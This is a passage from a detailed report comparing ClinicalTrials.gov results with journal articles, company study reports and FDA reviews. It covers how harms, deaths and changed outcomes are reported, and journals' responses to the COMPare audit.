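An article might omit serious adverse events because there were none. Several of the same researchers avoided this problem in a second study, *Comparison of serious adverse events posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Tang, Ravaud and colleagues, 2015), by starting with 300 trials that had posted at least one serious event. They found matching articles for 202. Twenty-six of those articles did not mention serious events, and four stated that none had occurred. The records for 12 of these 30 trials listed more than ten serious events, and six of those 12 listed more than 100. Another 33 articles gave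 incomplete numbers, such as only the events that the authors attributed to the drug.

The remaining 139 articles gave the number of serious events for each group. In 44 of them, the number differed from the ClinicalTrials.gov record, and in 31 of those 44 the record had more events. Only 33 of the original 300 trials had an article that matched the record's numbers and described every type of serious event.

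An earlier sample had shown the same tendency. Hartung, Zarin and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting discrepancies between the ClinicalTrials.gov results database and peer-reviewed publications*, examined 110 trials that finished before 2009 and were among the first to post results. The number of people with serious adverse events differed between the two sources for 38 trials, and ClinicalTrials.gov had the higher number in 33 of them. If the differences were random errors, each source would have the higher number about equally often, and a split this uneven would occur fewer than once in 100,000 times. Articles could still have lower numbers without any concealment if authors often count only events they blame on the drug, or stop counting earlier.

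Becker (2015), in *Reporting Of Results In Clinicaltrials.gov And High-Impact Journals*, a Yale thesis, compared the ClinicalTrials.gov records of 95 trials with the 96 articles about them that leading journals published between July 2010 and June 2011. All but one of the articles had at least one discrepancy. The version of the study in *JAMA* put the number of articles with discrepancies at 93, according to Gaffney (2014), in *Study Finds Widespread Problems in Reporting of Clinical Trial Results*, a trade news report. Both counts include any mismatch in the details of the trial. Of the 102 primary outcomes whose results Becker could compare, 21 differed between the sources, and only six differed enough to change how a reader would interpret them.

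Of the 2,089 secondary outcomes Becker found, 30% appeared in both sources, 20% only in the record and 50% only in the article. The form matters most for the 421 that appeared only in the record, because a reader of the article would not know that the researchers had measured them. The 1,049 that appeared only in articles are harder to interpret. Many could be legitimate, since sponsors need not post exploratory measures, but others may be measures that researchers chose after seeing the data.

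A later study of similar journals, *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020), found at least one discrepancy in the results of 74% of phase III trials (large, late-stage trials) published between January 2016 and June 2017. This is lower than Becker's figure, but the study covered only one phase and a narrower set of discrepancies, so it is weak evidence that reporting improved.

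### Deaths before and after the rule

Before the Final Rule added a required field for deaths from any cause, sponsors could report these deaths in the flow table, among the serious adverse events, as an outcome, or not at all.

*Assessing the Completeness of Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (Camasso, Herring and colleagues, 2026) covers 92 trials of knee replacement, 60 that started before the rule took effect and 32 that started afterwards. It counts a source as reporting deaths if the source gave any number, including zero.

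| Trials with no figure for deaths | Started before the rule (60) | Started after the rule (32) |
|---|---:|---:|
| In the posted record | 23 (38%) | 1 (3%) |
| In the journal article | 52 (87%) | 25 (78%) |

A drop as large as the one in the first row would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. But the study has no control group, so something other than the rule could have caused the drop, such as researchers becoming more careful about reporting deaths in general. The articles provide a rough check because they describe the same trials but are not subject to the rule. They improved only from 87% to 78%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so a general increase in care is unlikely to be the explanation.

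The mix of trials also changed. The researchers estimated that 36 of the 60 earlier trials were of the kind that federal law covers, compared with 27 of the 32 later ones. Sponsors of the other trials posted results voluntarily and may have been less thorough. The change in mix cannot account for the whole improvement. Even if all 23 gaps in the earlier records came from the 24 trials outside the law, the same rate among the five later trials outside the law would have produced about five gaps, and the later records had only one.

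Camasso and colleagues also divided the trials by start date, which probably makes the rule's effect look smaller than it was. The new requirement depends on when a trial finished collecting data for its primary outcome, so a trial that ran from 2015 to 2018 would count as "before" even though its sponsor had to fill in the new field.

Most of the death counts the field added were zeros. Of the 31 later records that gave a figure, 28 reported no deaths and three reported at least one. Three of the later articles also reported deaths, so the articles probably left out mainly the fact that nobody had died. Seven of the later articles gave a figure for deaths, and three of those seven reported deaths, compared with three of the 31 records. Authors who mention mortality only when someone has died make an operation look more dangerous than it is, and nobody can correct the estimate without the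 zeros.

Unreported zeros also inflate the number of mismatches for other harms. The number of people with serious adverse events did not match between the ClinicalTrials.gov record and the article in 80 of the 92 knee trials, but in 37 of those 80, the record gave zero and the article gave no number.

Camasso and colleagues concluded that the rule did not significantly improve reporting, because their score for the reporting of harms showed no significant change in January 2017. The score runs from 0 to 7, with one point for each of seven items. Only one item is for deaths, two are for the total number of events, which the rule leaves optional, and four are for items in tables that sponsors had been filing since 2009. An increase from 62% to 97% in the reporting of deaths therefore raises the average score by about a third of a point, which is hard to detect in 92 trials. The separate figures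 for deaths are a better test of the new field than the score.

Anaesthesia trials show a similar pattern. In *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*, Vuković and Pranić (2025) compared the records of 258 trials with their articles, checking items that included results, harms, eligibility criteria and enrolment dates. Only the reporting of deaths improved over time. In 76 of the records (29.5%) the sponsor had given no figure for deaths, and none of these 76 trials came under the rule. The later group must be small, since only 62 of the articles appeared in 2017 or afterwards. Vuković and Pranić ran many comparisons without adjusting for the number, which makes chance findings more likely, but chance is unlikely to explain the improvement in reporting deaths (p < 0.001).

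If better reporting habits in general were the cause, other items should have improved too. Most of those items were already compulsory, or the rule changed them little. More plausibly, sponsors reported deaths because the form now included a direct question about them.

Two studies without a comparable earlier group found that sponsors almost always fill in the new field for deaths. Paladin and Pranić found a figure in the records of all 17 allergy trials that finished after the rule took effect. *Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications* (Strikić and Pranić, 2026) reports that all 68 records of COVID-19 treatment trials registered from January 2020 onwards included one. By the paper's detailed count, 14 of the matching articles (21%) had no figure for deaths, though its abstract gives the number as 11.

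Those omissions are more worrying than the ones in the knee trials, because many COVID-19 patients died. The records listed at least one death in 47 trials, while the articles did so in 42. In at least five trials, then, the article reported none of the deaths that the sponsor had posted.

*Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (Jerčić Martinić-Cezar, Pranić and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 trials and found deaths reported in 27 articles (60%) but only 20 records (44%). At least seven trials therefore had deaths in the article that were missing from the record. These trials had posted results by May 2019, so most of them probably finished before the dedicated field for deaths existed. Only eight of the 20 records with deaths used that field, while the other 12 listed them in the flow table, the outcome results or the adverse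 event tables. This fits the other evidence, since without a field for deaths the record was no more reliable than an article.

Each of these studies covers a single specialty, and most are small, as is typical of the field. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*, a systematic review of 89 papers that compared registrations with articles, found a median sample of 68 among the papers that looked at outcomes. Pranić co-wrote four of the five studies of deaths, so they are less independent than they seem. The knee study, however, came from a different group and found the largest change.

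### Fields that sponsors could leave blank

The rule added a field for deaths and made it compulsory at the same time, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated using the figures for deaths alone. Fields that had already been optional for years help separate them. In the preamble to the Final Rule, HHS reported that by 2015, nearly 60% of the relevant records gave the time frame for adverse events, and 74% gave the collection approach, meaning whether the researchers checked for events systematically.

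A clear majority of sponsors therefore fill in an optional field. If a field for deaths had been optional, about as many might have filled it in, and the rest of the increase to nearly 100% would be due to the requirement. This estimate is rough, because sponsors may find some questions easier to answer than others. But it suggests that making a field compulsory matters most for a minority of sponsors, perhaps a quarter to two-fifths. These could include the sponsors with the most to hide, but we can't tell that from a completion rate.

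Reporting why participants left a trial is still optional. Among the 183 records in which Riveros and colleagues found the number of people who stopped treatment, 124 (68%) gave reasons for each group, compared with 79% of articles. Only 8% of records and 7% of articles explained why participants were missing from the analysis. Some trials would have had nothing to explain because they analysed everyone who started. If that was true of only about 31% of them, as in Zarin and colleagues' sample, about one in nine of the records with exclusions explained them. HHS has since made it compulsory to explain why participants were excluded from the analysis.

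A vaguely worded requirement, such as the statute's call for "scientifically appropriate" tests, can lead to less complete reporting than making an item optional. Vuković and Pranić found that 179 of the 258 anaesthesia trial records (69%) lacked a p-value, the name of a statistical method, or both. Most of those sponsors had filed before the Final Rule specified when an analysis is required. They could argue that no test was appropriate, whereas a sponsor who leaves the time frame blank has no such excuse once that field is required.

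Hong, Basista and Tse, who worked for or with the National Library of Medicine, studied how researchers had collected adverse events in trials that finished under the rule. They presented *Characterizing Adverse Event Methods Reported in ClinicalTrials.gov and Publications* at the 2025 Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing. From a randomly ordered list of drug trials, they took the first 40 that had both posted results and a main article. Both sources stated the collection approach for only four trials. The rule requires sponsors to state it in the record, so it was presumably missing mostly from the articles, although Hong and colleagues did not check appendices or protocols, where authors may have described it. Readers who compare two articles without this information might think one drug is safer when its researchers had only waited for participants to report problems.

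The frequency threshold is also required on ClinicalTrials.gov, but authors can choose whether to include it in an article. It appeared in all 68 COVID-19 records that Strikić and Pranić examined, but in only 24% of the articles. In transfusion medicine, Jerčić Martinić-Cezar and colleagues found no threshold in 40 of 45 articles. If an article lists no nausea and gives no threshold, readers cannot tell whether no participant had nausea or the authors left out events that affected fewer than, say, one participant in ten.

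### When the two sources disagree

The records' advantage on serious events does not extend to other adverse events. In 55 of the COVID-19 trials, the record and the article differed on how many people had other adverse events. The record had the lower number in 30 of these and the higher number in 14, and the remaining articles had no number. A likely reason is that sponsors applied the frequency threshold to the record but not to the article.

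Even for serious events, the article is sometimes more complete than the record. Vuković and Pranić found 33 anaesthesia trials in which the article included a type of serious event missing from the record, and 20 in which the record included one missing from the article. Universities and other non-industry funders supported 79% of these trials, and may have fewer staff to prepare filings. In the same study, industry-funded trials reported other adverse events more consistently.

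A few studies identified the events that articles left out. The review *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* compared serious events in eight trials and found 13 in the records but nine in the articles. The four missing events, all in the MDMA groups, were cancer that had spread to the brain or spinal cord, a broken collarbone, a fainting episode and suicidal behaviour.

The investigators may have thought that the drug had nothing to do with a tumour or a broken bone. But readers would want to know about suicidal behaviour in a trial of a mind-altering drug, whatever the investigators thought had caused it. For other adverse events, the review could compare only five trials, and found 1,487 events in the records and 661 in the articles.

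Articles sometimes leave out a small number of events from trials where safety matters a great deal. Toomey, Adams-Phipps and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of controlled human infection studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined studies in which healthy volunteers agree to be infected. Forty-six of these studies had both posted results and an article. They found a discrepancy rate of 40%, even though they counted only contradictions and not items missing from one source. The records contained 29 serious events, five of which appeared in none of the articles, so anyone who relied on the articles would have missed about one in six.

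The number of people who leave a trial because of harm is especially likely to differ between the posted record and the article. Hong and colleagues found it in both sources for 35 of the 40 trials they studied, and the two numbers differed in 20 of those. Paladin and Pranić found different numbers in five of the 45 allergy trials, and the article had the higher number in four of the five. The numbers can differ without an error, because the record and the article may use different definitions. The invented company's figure for the drug arm was 18 or four, depending on how it defined "completed", and it could report one in the record and the other in the article.

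Timing can produce differences too. Authors may write their article before the last follow-up visits and file the record afterwards, or correct one source and forget the other. Strikić and Pranić reduced this problem by using the version of each record that was available when the article came out. Many other studies used the latest version, so some of the discrepancies they found may come from later corrections.

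Comparing the two sources might still deter selective reporting if journals did it before publication. At least one experiment has tested a version of this by sending peer reviewers information about a trial's registration. According to the systematic review of discrepancies, this had no detectable effect on the number of mismatched outcomes in the published articles. Reviewers may need a specific instruction to check for mismatches. Another team has tried assigning one reviewer to that task, but only to find out whether it was practical.

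Comparing posted tables with journal articles cannot show which source is right. Hartung and colleagues acknowledged this about their own results, although they thought the ClinicalTrials.gov record might give a fuller account of harms. The same company usually supplies both sets of numbers, so both could omit the same event even when they agree. To check for such omissions, a researcher needs individual participant data or the full report that the company wrote for regulators.

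## Posted tables compared with complete internal reports and FDA reviews

A company that wants to sell a drug writes a clinical study report on each trial for regulators. The report details the design, methods, analyses and results, often with the protocol and data on individual participants attached. *Benefits and harms of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines* (Jørgensen, Gøtzsche and Jefferson, 2020) compared the documents for 24 vaccine studies. The median length was 1,351 pages for the study report, 32 for the ClinicalTrials.gov record and 11 for the journal article.

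Researchers can count omissions by comparing a company's full study report with its posted table and article. If the invented company's full report lists dizziness, light-headedness and vertigo, but neither the table nor the article does, researchers know that the company recorded these events and left them out. But the company also writes the full report, so researchers cannot use it to find harms that nobody recorded.

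FDA reviews are a more independent check. As the physician Steven Woloshin explained in a 2016 interview, *ClinicalTrials.gov and Drugs@fda.gov Report Complementary Information*, FDA staff have the data on individual participants, unlike a journal's reviewers, so they can look at every outcome and redo the analysis as they think best.

### Which reports researchers can obtain

Study reports are usually confidential, and the ones researchers obtain are not a random sample. Much of the evidence comes from the Multiple Data Sources project, which studied gabapentin for nerve pain and quetiapine for depression in bipolar disorder. According to its final report, *The Benefits and Challenges of Using Multiple Sources of Information*, all the internal company documents it used had become public through lawsuits. When the researchers asked for more, Pfizer, which makes gabapentin, sent nothing, and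 AstraZeneca, which makes quetiapine, declined. Lawsuits tend to involve drugs whose makers are accused of wrongdoing, so these trials may have worse omissions than most.

The researchers also had ties to the litigation. One had been an unpaid expert witness for the law firm suing Pfizer, and a fund from that firm helped pay two others. The researchers published their data, so others can check their counts.

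Other teams relied on regulators or on companies that agreed to share, which may favour companies with less to hide. Jørgensen and colleagues got their reports from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and GlaxoSmithKline, and every report was incomplete or redacted. For the four studies with reports from both sources, the EMA's copies were only 22% as long as GlaxoSmithKline's.

Nearly all the trials are old. The six gabapentin trials with full reports ran between 1996 and 2003, before ClinicalTrials.gov accepted results, and every HPV record with results had them before the Final Rule took effect. These comparisons therefore measure what companies leave out when they can, and test only the parts of the form that were in place before the rule.

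### How selection rules shorten a list of harms

*Opportunities for selective reporting of harms in randomized clinical trials* is the project's most direct test of frequency thresholds. The researchers collected 124 documents on 21 gabapentin trials and seven quetiapine trials, including journal articles, conference abstracts, registry entries and FDA reviews. Eight were full study reports, six for gabapentin and two for quetiapine. The researchers looked at adverse events that participants mentioned unprompted or in answer to a general question, because authors did not apply frequency thresholds to harms they had measured in every participant.

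All eight full reports appeared to list every such event, and no public document did so for any trial. To see how much a rule could remove, the researchers applied each of their 45 combinations of cut-off, participant group and between-group difference to the eight full reports. One quetiapine trial had recorded 316 kinds of event:

| Rule for listing an event | Kinds listed | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
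| No rule (full study report) | 316 | 100% |
| At least 1% of participants in any group | 126 | 40% |
| At least 2% of participants in any group | 67 | 21% |
| At least 10% of those on quetiapine, and twice the placebo rate | 5 | 2% |

The table counts each kind of event once, however many people it affected. Even the mildest rule removed 190 kinds, each of which affected fewer than 1% of the people in every group. In a group of 200, that would be one person at most. Many of these events must have been coincidences, such as a cold or a sprained ankle, but a rare side effect would look the same in a single trial.

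Every public document on this trial that stated a rule used the strictest one. That rule raises the cut-off, ignores events that are common only on placebo, and requires a large difference between the groups, so the higher percentage is only part of the reason the count falls from 67 kinds of event to five. In the invented blood-pressure trial, the same rule would leave no events, because none affected 10% of the drug arm, while the legal threshold keeps three.

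Readers often could not tell that authors had applied a rule for choosing which adverse events to list. Of the 47 gabapentin documents that gave any results on adverse events, 15 stated a rule, as did 19 of the 22 quetiapine documents. Seven trials had several documents that stated a rule, and for two of those trials the documents listed different events. In another trial, a public document left out events that met its own stated rule.

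The researchers found no sign that anyone had fixed a rule in advance, although the full reports included the protocols. Authors could have tried several rules and kept the one that gave the most convenient list, but the documents do not show whether any did.

Fixing the rule in advance would stop authors from choosing it to suit the results, but the researchers argue that any rule based on results still biases later reviews that combine trials. The bias depends on the rule. Suppose an event is equally common on a drug and a placebo, and two trials each have 200 people per arm. By chance, the first trial has 12 cases on the drug and eight on the placebo, and the second has eight and 12. If a rule lists only events that affect more than 5% of the drug arm, a reviewer sees only the first trial's cases and concludes that the drug makes the event 50% more common. The Final Rule lists an event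 that passes the threshold in any arm, so both trials' cases appear and the totals are 20 and 20. It still leaves out trials in which the event was uncommon in both arms, but it applies the same threshold to the drug and the placebo.

### What the studies reveal about the 5 percent rule

The quetiapine figures show that frequency thresholds can remove most of a list, but they are weaker evidence about the 5 percent rule on ClinicalTrials.gov. The researchers searched registries only up to October 2014, and Pfizer had not registered its gabapentin trials. Most of the public documents were articles and conference abstracts, whose authors could choose any threshold.

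The table shows that the legal rule would have kept at least the five kinds of event that passed the strictest test. It would have kept at most 67 of the 316, because any event that exceeds 5% in some arm also reaches 2%. Any rarer events that counted as serious would have gone into the table of serious events.

That table seems to make a large difference. *Harms are assessed inconsistently and reported inadequately Part 2* (Mayo-Wilson, Fusco and colleagues, 2019) found that no public source for the gabapentin and quetiapine trials listed all the serious events in the internal documents for the same trial. The results were very different for the HPV vaccine studies, most of which had posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The totals below combine the vaccine and comparison groups.

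| Harms in the HPV vaccine studies | Study reports | Posted records | Journal articles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants with a serious harm | 2,761 | 2,747 (99%) | 2,475 (90%) |
| Participants with a newly diagnosed illness | 28,272 | 9,653 (34%) | 9,541 (34%) |
| General harms, such as headache and fatigue (events) | 69,915 | 42,029 (60%) | 39,791 (57%) |

The posted records included almost every participant with a serious harm, even though five of the 24 studies had no posted results. They left out two-thirds of the participants with a newly diagnosed illness, almost as many as the articles did. One would expect this from a form that requires all serious events but only those other events above a frequency threshold.

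The 5% threshold may not be the only cause. Merck's study reports had a category called "new medical history" for all newly reported diagnoses, but its posted records did not mention it. For one Merck trial, the study report contained 35,546 such diagnoses and the posted record contained 329. Jørgensen and colleagues did not test how many of the missing diagnoses fell below 5%, so Merck should perhaps have posted some of them.

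The omissions did not change the overall comparison between the vaccine and comparison groups. When Jørgensen and colleagues combined the trials, the risk of a serious harm in the vaccine group was 1.01 times that in the comparison group, whether they used study reports or posted records. For headache, the figures were 1.06 with study reports and 1.07 with posted records. No combined estimate differed significantly between the two types of document, which suggests that the missing events came from both groups in similar proportions. But the comparison leaves out seven of the team's 20 outcomes, for which the posted records had no data.

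Paludan-Müller, Créquit and Boutron (2021), in *Reporting of harms in oncological clinical study reports*, examined 42 trials that companies had submitted to the EMA for newer cancer drugs. All 36 ClinicalTrials.gov records with results gave the number of patients with a serious adverse event, compared with 16 of 32 articles. However, the number in the registries differed from the number in the study report in 15 of 32 trials.

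Paludan-Müller and colleagues suggest that frequency thresholds might explain some of the discrepancies in their study. Thresholds cannot explain discrepancies in serious adverse events, because the table for those events has no threshold. A more likely cause is that one document covers a longer follow-up. In one HPV study, the posted record listed ten deaths, while the article, written at an interim stage, reported none.

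The sources for the cancer trials disagreed most on how many people stopped because of an adverse event. The numbers differed between registries and study reports in 23 of 26 trials, and between articles and study reports in 18 of 20. ClinicalTrials.gov lists these departures under the optional reasons for leaving, and companies decide what counts as completing the trial.

Cancer researchers grade adverse events from 1 to 5, where grade 3 is severe and grade 5 is death. The cancer study found the number of patients with an event of grade 3 or above in 36 of 37 study reports and 14 of 32 articles, but in no registry record. The form does not request this number. A severe rash that does not endanger the patient or lead to a hospital stay may therefore look the same in the posted table as a mild one.

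Voluntary registries offer a rough comparison with the compulsory one. *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues, 2013) covered 101 trials whose manufacturers had given full reports to Germany's health technology assessment agency. Those reports had complete information on 86% of 1,080 outcomes, compared with 39% for articles and registry reports combined. The registry reports came from companies' own sites or a voluntary industry database, and they gave complete figures for serious adverse events in 37 of the 50 trials that had one (74%). In the cancer study, every ClinicalTrials.gov record gave the number of patients affected by such events. The trials and definitions differ, but the gap fits other evidence that companies fill in compulsory fields more reliably.

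### Many results for one outcome

The gabapentin and quetiapine documents also show how many results a company can choose from when it reports benefits. The project's final report counted 214 outcomes in the gabapentin trials and 81 in the quetiapine trials, within a few broad domains. Pain intensity accounted for 119 of the gabapentin outcomes, and depression for 44 of the quetiapine outcomes. The researchers counted a new outcome whenever the measurement, the metric, the method of combining participants' results or the time point changed. Some, but not all, of the results were statistically significant.

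Some articles and one FDA review combined gabapentin results using methods that did not appear in the study reports. Another study, summarised by NEJM Clinician, examined gabapentin documents from litigation and found that the primary outcomes in eight of 12 published reports differed from those the company had specified in advance.

Gabapentin looked less effective when the researchers included the internal documents. Its average benefit over placebo ranged from 0.46 to 0.31 standard deviations of the pain score, depending on which documents they used, but remained statistically significant. The estimate for quetiapine hardly changed, staying between 0.42 and 0.44. These calculations held the measurement and time point constant, so they do not show how the estimates would change with different choices among the 119 versions of pain intensity.

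A harm that researchers measure in every participant can also have many different results. *Harms are assessed inconsistently and reported inadequately part 1* (Mayo-Wilson, 2019) looked at six areas in the quetiapine trials, including weight, cholesterol and heart problems. Public documents contained 159 results, while internal documents contained 636. Of the public results, 58% had enough detail to calculate the effect size and its uncertainty, compared with 99% of the internal results.

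A registration can also omit differences between doses. AstraZeneca's entries for five quetiapine trials listed a single treatment, "quetiapine fumarate", although other documents showed that participants received either 300 mg or 600 mg. The Final Rule addresses this by requiring a description of each arm.

### Posted results checked against FDA reviews

Only one of these comparisons was designed to test whether the numbers on ClinicalTrials.gov are correct. *ClinicalTrials.gov and Drugs@FDA* (Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, 2016) compared the posted results of 100 randomised trials with the FDA's medical and statistical reviews. The trials covered 32 drugs, from 24 companies, that the FDA approved between January 2013 and July 2014.

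Of the 137 primary outcomes in the posted records, 130 (95%) had the same definition in the FDA review and 107 (78%) had matching results. Most of the differences in results were below 10%. The main results of 14 trials could not be checked. Companies knew the FDA had their data, so they had a strong reason to post the same primary result.

For other results, the reviews were often less complete than the records. The FDA reviews gave results for only 367 (19%) of the 1,927 secondary outcomes listed in the records. Reviewers focus on the outcomes that matter for approval and often combine adverse events from several trials. The posted record is therefore the more detailed public source on most secondary outcomes, although outsiders cannot check it.

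Few trials allowed a check on harms, and the results were less reassuring. Schwartz and colleagues could compare serious adverse events in 14 of the 96 trials that had one in either source, and the number of people affected differed in seven. They could compare deaths in 25 of 62 trials, and the two sources differed in 17. These records predate the required field for deaths from any cause. The comparable trials are also too few, and too unlike the rest, to give an error rate for the site.

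The National Library of Medicine paid for this check of its own website, and some of its staff took part. The sample also leaves out trials without posted results and trials of drugs that never reached the market. Woloshin added that a trial with accurate numbers can still be unsound. FDA reviewers may object to the dose of a comparison drug or to an untested questionnaire, and readers could not detect the problem from a results table.

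FDA documents can also show whether articles matched the original plan more closely after the 2007 law. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* examined trials of high-risk heart devices. Articles reported the same primary outcome as the FDA documents for 24 of 28 trials (86%) completed before the law and 96 of 100 (96%) completed afterwards. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the law changed more than one thing at once.

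### A complete list or a chosen one

*Opportunities for selective reporting of harms in randomized clinical trials* calls for lawmakers, regulators or journals to require every adverse event to be reported on ClinicalTrials.gov or another registry. It also gives a strong argument against relying on such a list. A table with hundreds of events, most of them unrelated to the drug, could overwhelm doctors and patients, and might hide the few harms that matter while looking transparent.

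Full study reports are even harder to use. Two members of the project team each needed at least five eight-hour days to extract the data from a single report. The raw data on individual participants came without a guide to the variables, and the team spent months working out what the variables meant. Few patients or doctors could do this work, so most depend on somebody's summary.

The researchers proposed specifying in advance which adverse events a trial would collect and report in summaries such as journal articles. Trials of the same drug could share a core list, chosen partly for what matters to patients. A quetiapine list might include weight gain and daytime sleepiness, and every trial would report both, however few people they affected. The choice of which harms to include in the summary would then not depend on the results. But nobody can list an unexpected harm in advance, so readers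 would still need the complete record.

Grouping related events could make that record easier to read. In *Harms were detected but not reported in six clinical trials of gabapentin* (2023), Mayo-Wilson, Qureshi and colleagues went back to the data on individual participants and counted events by specific term, intermediate category and body system. They found important harms that neither the published trial reports nor later reviews had included. Nervous system harms were more common than earlier reports had suggested, and combining related events made the researchers more confident that gabapentin might cause these harms. They also found possible harms to digestion, breathing and other functions.

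The organ-system totals that HHS proposed and then dropped would have let readers look for some of these patterns without the individual data. But totals cannot replace the separate rows, because a total can hide a dangerous event among trivial ones.

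## What edit histories and posted p-values show

Researchers have full study reports for only a small number of trials, most of them old. ClinicalTrials.gov offers weaker evidence about many more. Archived versions of its records show when a sponsor added, dropped or reworded an outcome. It also contains thousands of p-values. If too many of them fall just below 0.05, some sponsors have probably adjusted their analyses or withheld unfavorable results.

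### Outcome changes at German university hospitals

If the blood-pressure company changed its registered time point from 12 weeks to 8 before publishing the 8-week result, its article would match the current record. Readers could find the switch only by checking an earlier version of the record.

In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) examined 1,746 randomised trials that German university medical centres completed between 2009 and 2017. All had published results, and 80% were on ClinicalTrials.gov, with the rest on a German register that also keeps old versions. They compared each trial's primary outcomes at its start, at completion, when the first article appeared, and in the latest version of the record. They called a change major if a primary outcome was added, removed or swapped with a secondary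 one, and minor if only the details changed, such as the measuring instrument or the time point.

| When the record changed | Any change to a primary outcome | Major change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Between start and completion | 167 (10%) | 66 (4%) |
| Between completion and publication | 159 (9%) | 49 (3%) |
| After publication | 131 (8%) | 36 (2%) |
| At any of these times | 393 (23%) | 142 (8%) |

Some trials appear in more than one row. Changes made between completion and publication are the most suspicious, because the researchers may already have known the results. But Holst and colleagues did not know when each team had closed its dataset, and a team can do this well after completion.

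The labels "major" and "minor" are only a rough guide to the risk of bias. The invented company's switch from 12 weeks to 8 would count as minor, although it reduces the p-value among completers from 0.12 to 0.01. Splitting one outcome with two time points into two outcomes counts as major, even though the Final Rule requires sponsors to do that when they post results.

Holst and colleagues also read the articles for a random sample of 292 trials. In 120 of them (41%), the primary outcome in the article differed from the one in the latest record. In another 41 (14%), the article matched the latest record, but the primary outcome in the record had changed since the trial began. That makes 161 trials (55%) with a change, and someone who compared the article only with the latest record would have missed a quarter of them. Only two of the 161 articles disclosed a change. One explained that some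 primary outcomes would appear in a separate article, and the other said the new outcome was a more sensitive measure.

Industry sponsors changed their trial records far more often than other sponsors (47% against 14%). This could mean that companies switch outcomes more often or, as Holst and colleagues suggest, that they keep their records more up to date. If a university team changes its outcome but never edits the registration, the edit history doesn't show the change.

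### Changes in trials under the Final Rule

Newer studies show that changes remained common after January 2017. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) covers 54 trials that finished after the rule took effect and had both posted results and an article. A comparison of the first and latest versions of each record found that 51 trials (94%) had made more than a wording change to an outcome. In 26 trials (48%), the change could have altered how readers interpret a primary outcome. Of the 51 trials, 31 made changes after collecting the last data for the primary outcome and 19 after publication. In 46 of the 51, the change was not acknowledged in either the record or the article.

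These figures look much worse than the German ones, partly because Forbes and colleagues also counted changes to secondary outcomes. The results form probably explains why some of the changes came late. It requires details that registration does not, such as the type of average, and the library's reviewers send back vague entries. A sponsor that files results will therefore often have to revise its outcomes then. The most common change was added detail, found in 61% of the trials.

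*An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (Ying, Ninan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much detail sponsors add. For 150 trials, it compared the outcomes registered before the trial started with the latest versions, which included posted results. About half of the trials had registered after the Final Rule took effect. In the 75 trials checked for completeness, the share of fully defined outcomes rose from 13% at registration to 75% in the latest version.

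The added precision makes posted results easier to interpret, but it may come too late to limit selective reporting. A company that registered only "blood pressure" could post "mean change in systolic pressure at 8 weeks" and seem to have clarified its outcome, even if it chose that measure after seeing the results.

Some changes removed or added whole outcomes instead of adding detail. Of the 1,032 outcomes registered in advance, 203 (20%) were missing from the latest version, and 431 of the 1,260 outcomes in the latest version (34%) were new. Some of the missing outcomes may have been exploratory measures, for which the rule does not require results, and some of the new ones may have come from splitting an outcome by time point. Still, the trials most clearly subject to federal law had dropped 27% of their registered outcomes, compared with 13% for trials that were neither subject to the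 law nor funded by NIH, so the legal requirement evidently does not ensure that registered outcomes stay in the record.

Researchers running COVID-19 trials also made most of their outcome changes between versions of the registration, where readers of the current version would not see them. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* counted 87 changes to primary outcomes between the first and last registrations of 122 trials, but only nine between the last registration and the article. Researchers were somewhat more open about changes than in the German sample. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found that 19 of 87 registrations had changed a primary outcome, and that the publications justified eight of those changes. In *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled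 trials*, 104 of 212 trials reported primary outcomes that differed from the registered ones, and 16 gave a reason. Many teams designed these trials in a hurry, before anyone knew much about the disease, so they had better reasons than most to change their plans.

An edit history is useful only for checking fields that the sponsor fills in early, mainly each outcome's name, description, time point and type. Registration has no separate fields for the analysis population or the statistical test, and Holst and colleagues deliberately ignored changes to either. The invented trial's history would therefore not show that the company had planned to analyse all 400 participants and later dropped 54 of them. It also wouldn't help readers check the adverse event tables, which are empty until the company files its results.

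### Why a visible history does not prevent changes

A sponsor that changes an outcome without giving a reason faces no consequences unless someone checks the archive and acts on the change. Journal editors are well placed to do both, since they can reject an article or make its authors explain the change.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested whether editors would act on misreported outcomes. For six weeks in late 2015, they checked every trial published in five leading medical journals against the outcomes specified before it started. They took those outcomes from a pre-trial protocol if they could find one, and otherwise from the registry entry as it stood when the trial began. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline that lets researchers change outcomes if they say so in the article, so the team counted any declared change as correct reporting.

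Even by this standard, the articles correctly reported only 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 planned secondary outcomes. They also reported 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the 67 trials.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
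| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter. The *BMJ* published the two letters it received as online comments and formally corrected one trial.

Several editors thought that checking outcomes was somebody else's job. The *New England Journal* replied that interested readers could compare the article, registration and protocol themselves, but each comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours. *JAMA* said that inaccurate registrations were more the responsibility of the people who oversee the registries, but ClinicalTrials.gov staff do not judge whether a sponsor had a good reason to change its outcome. Both journals also said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although they had published unplanned ones.

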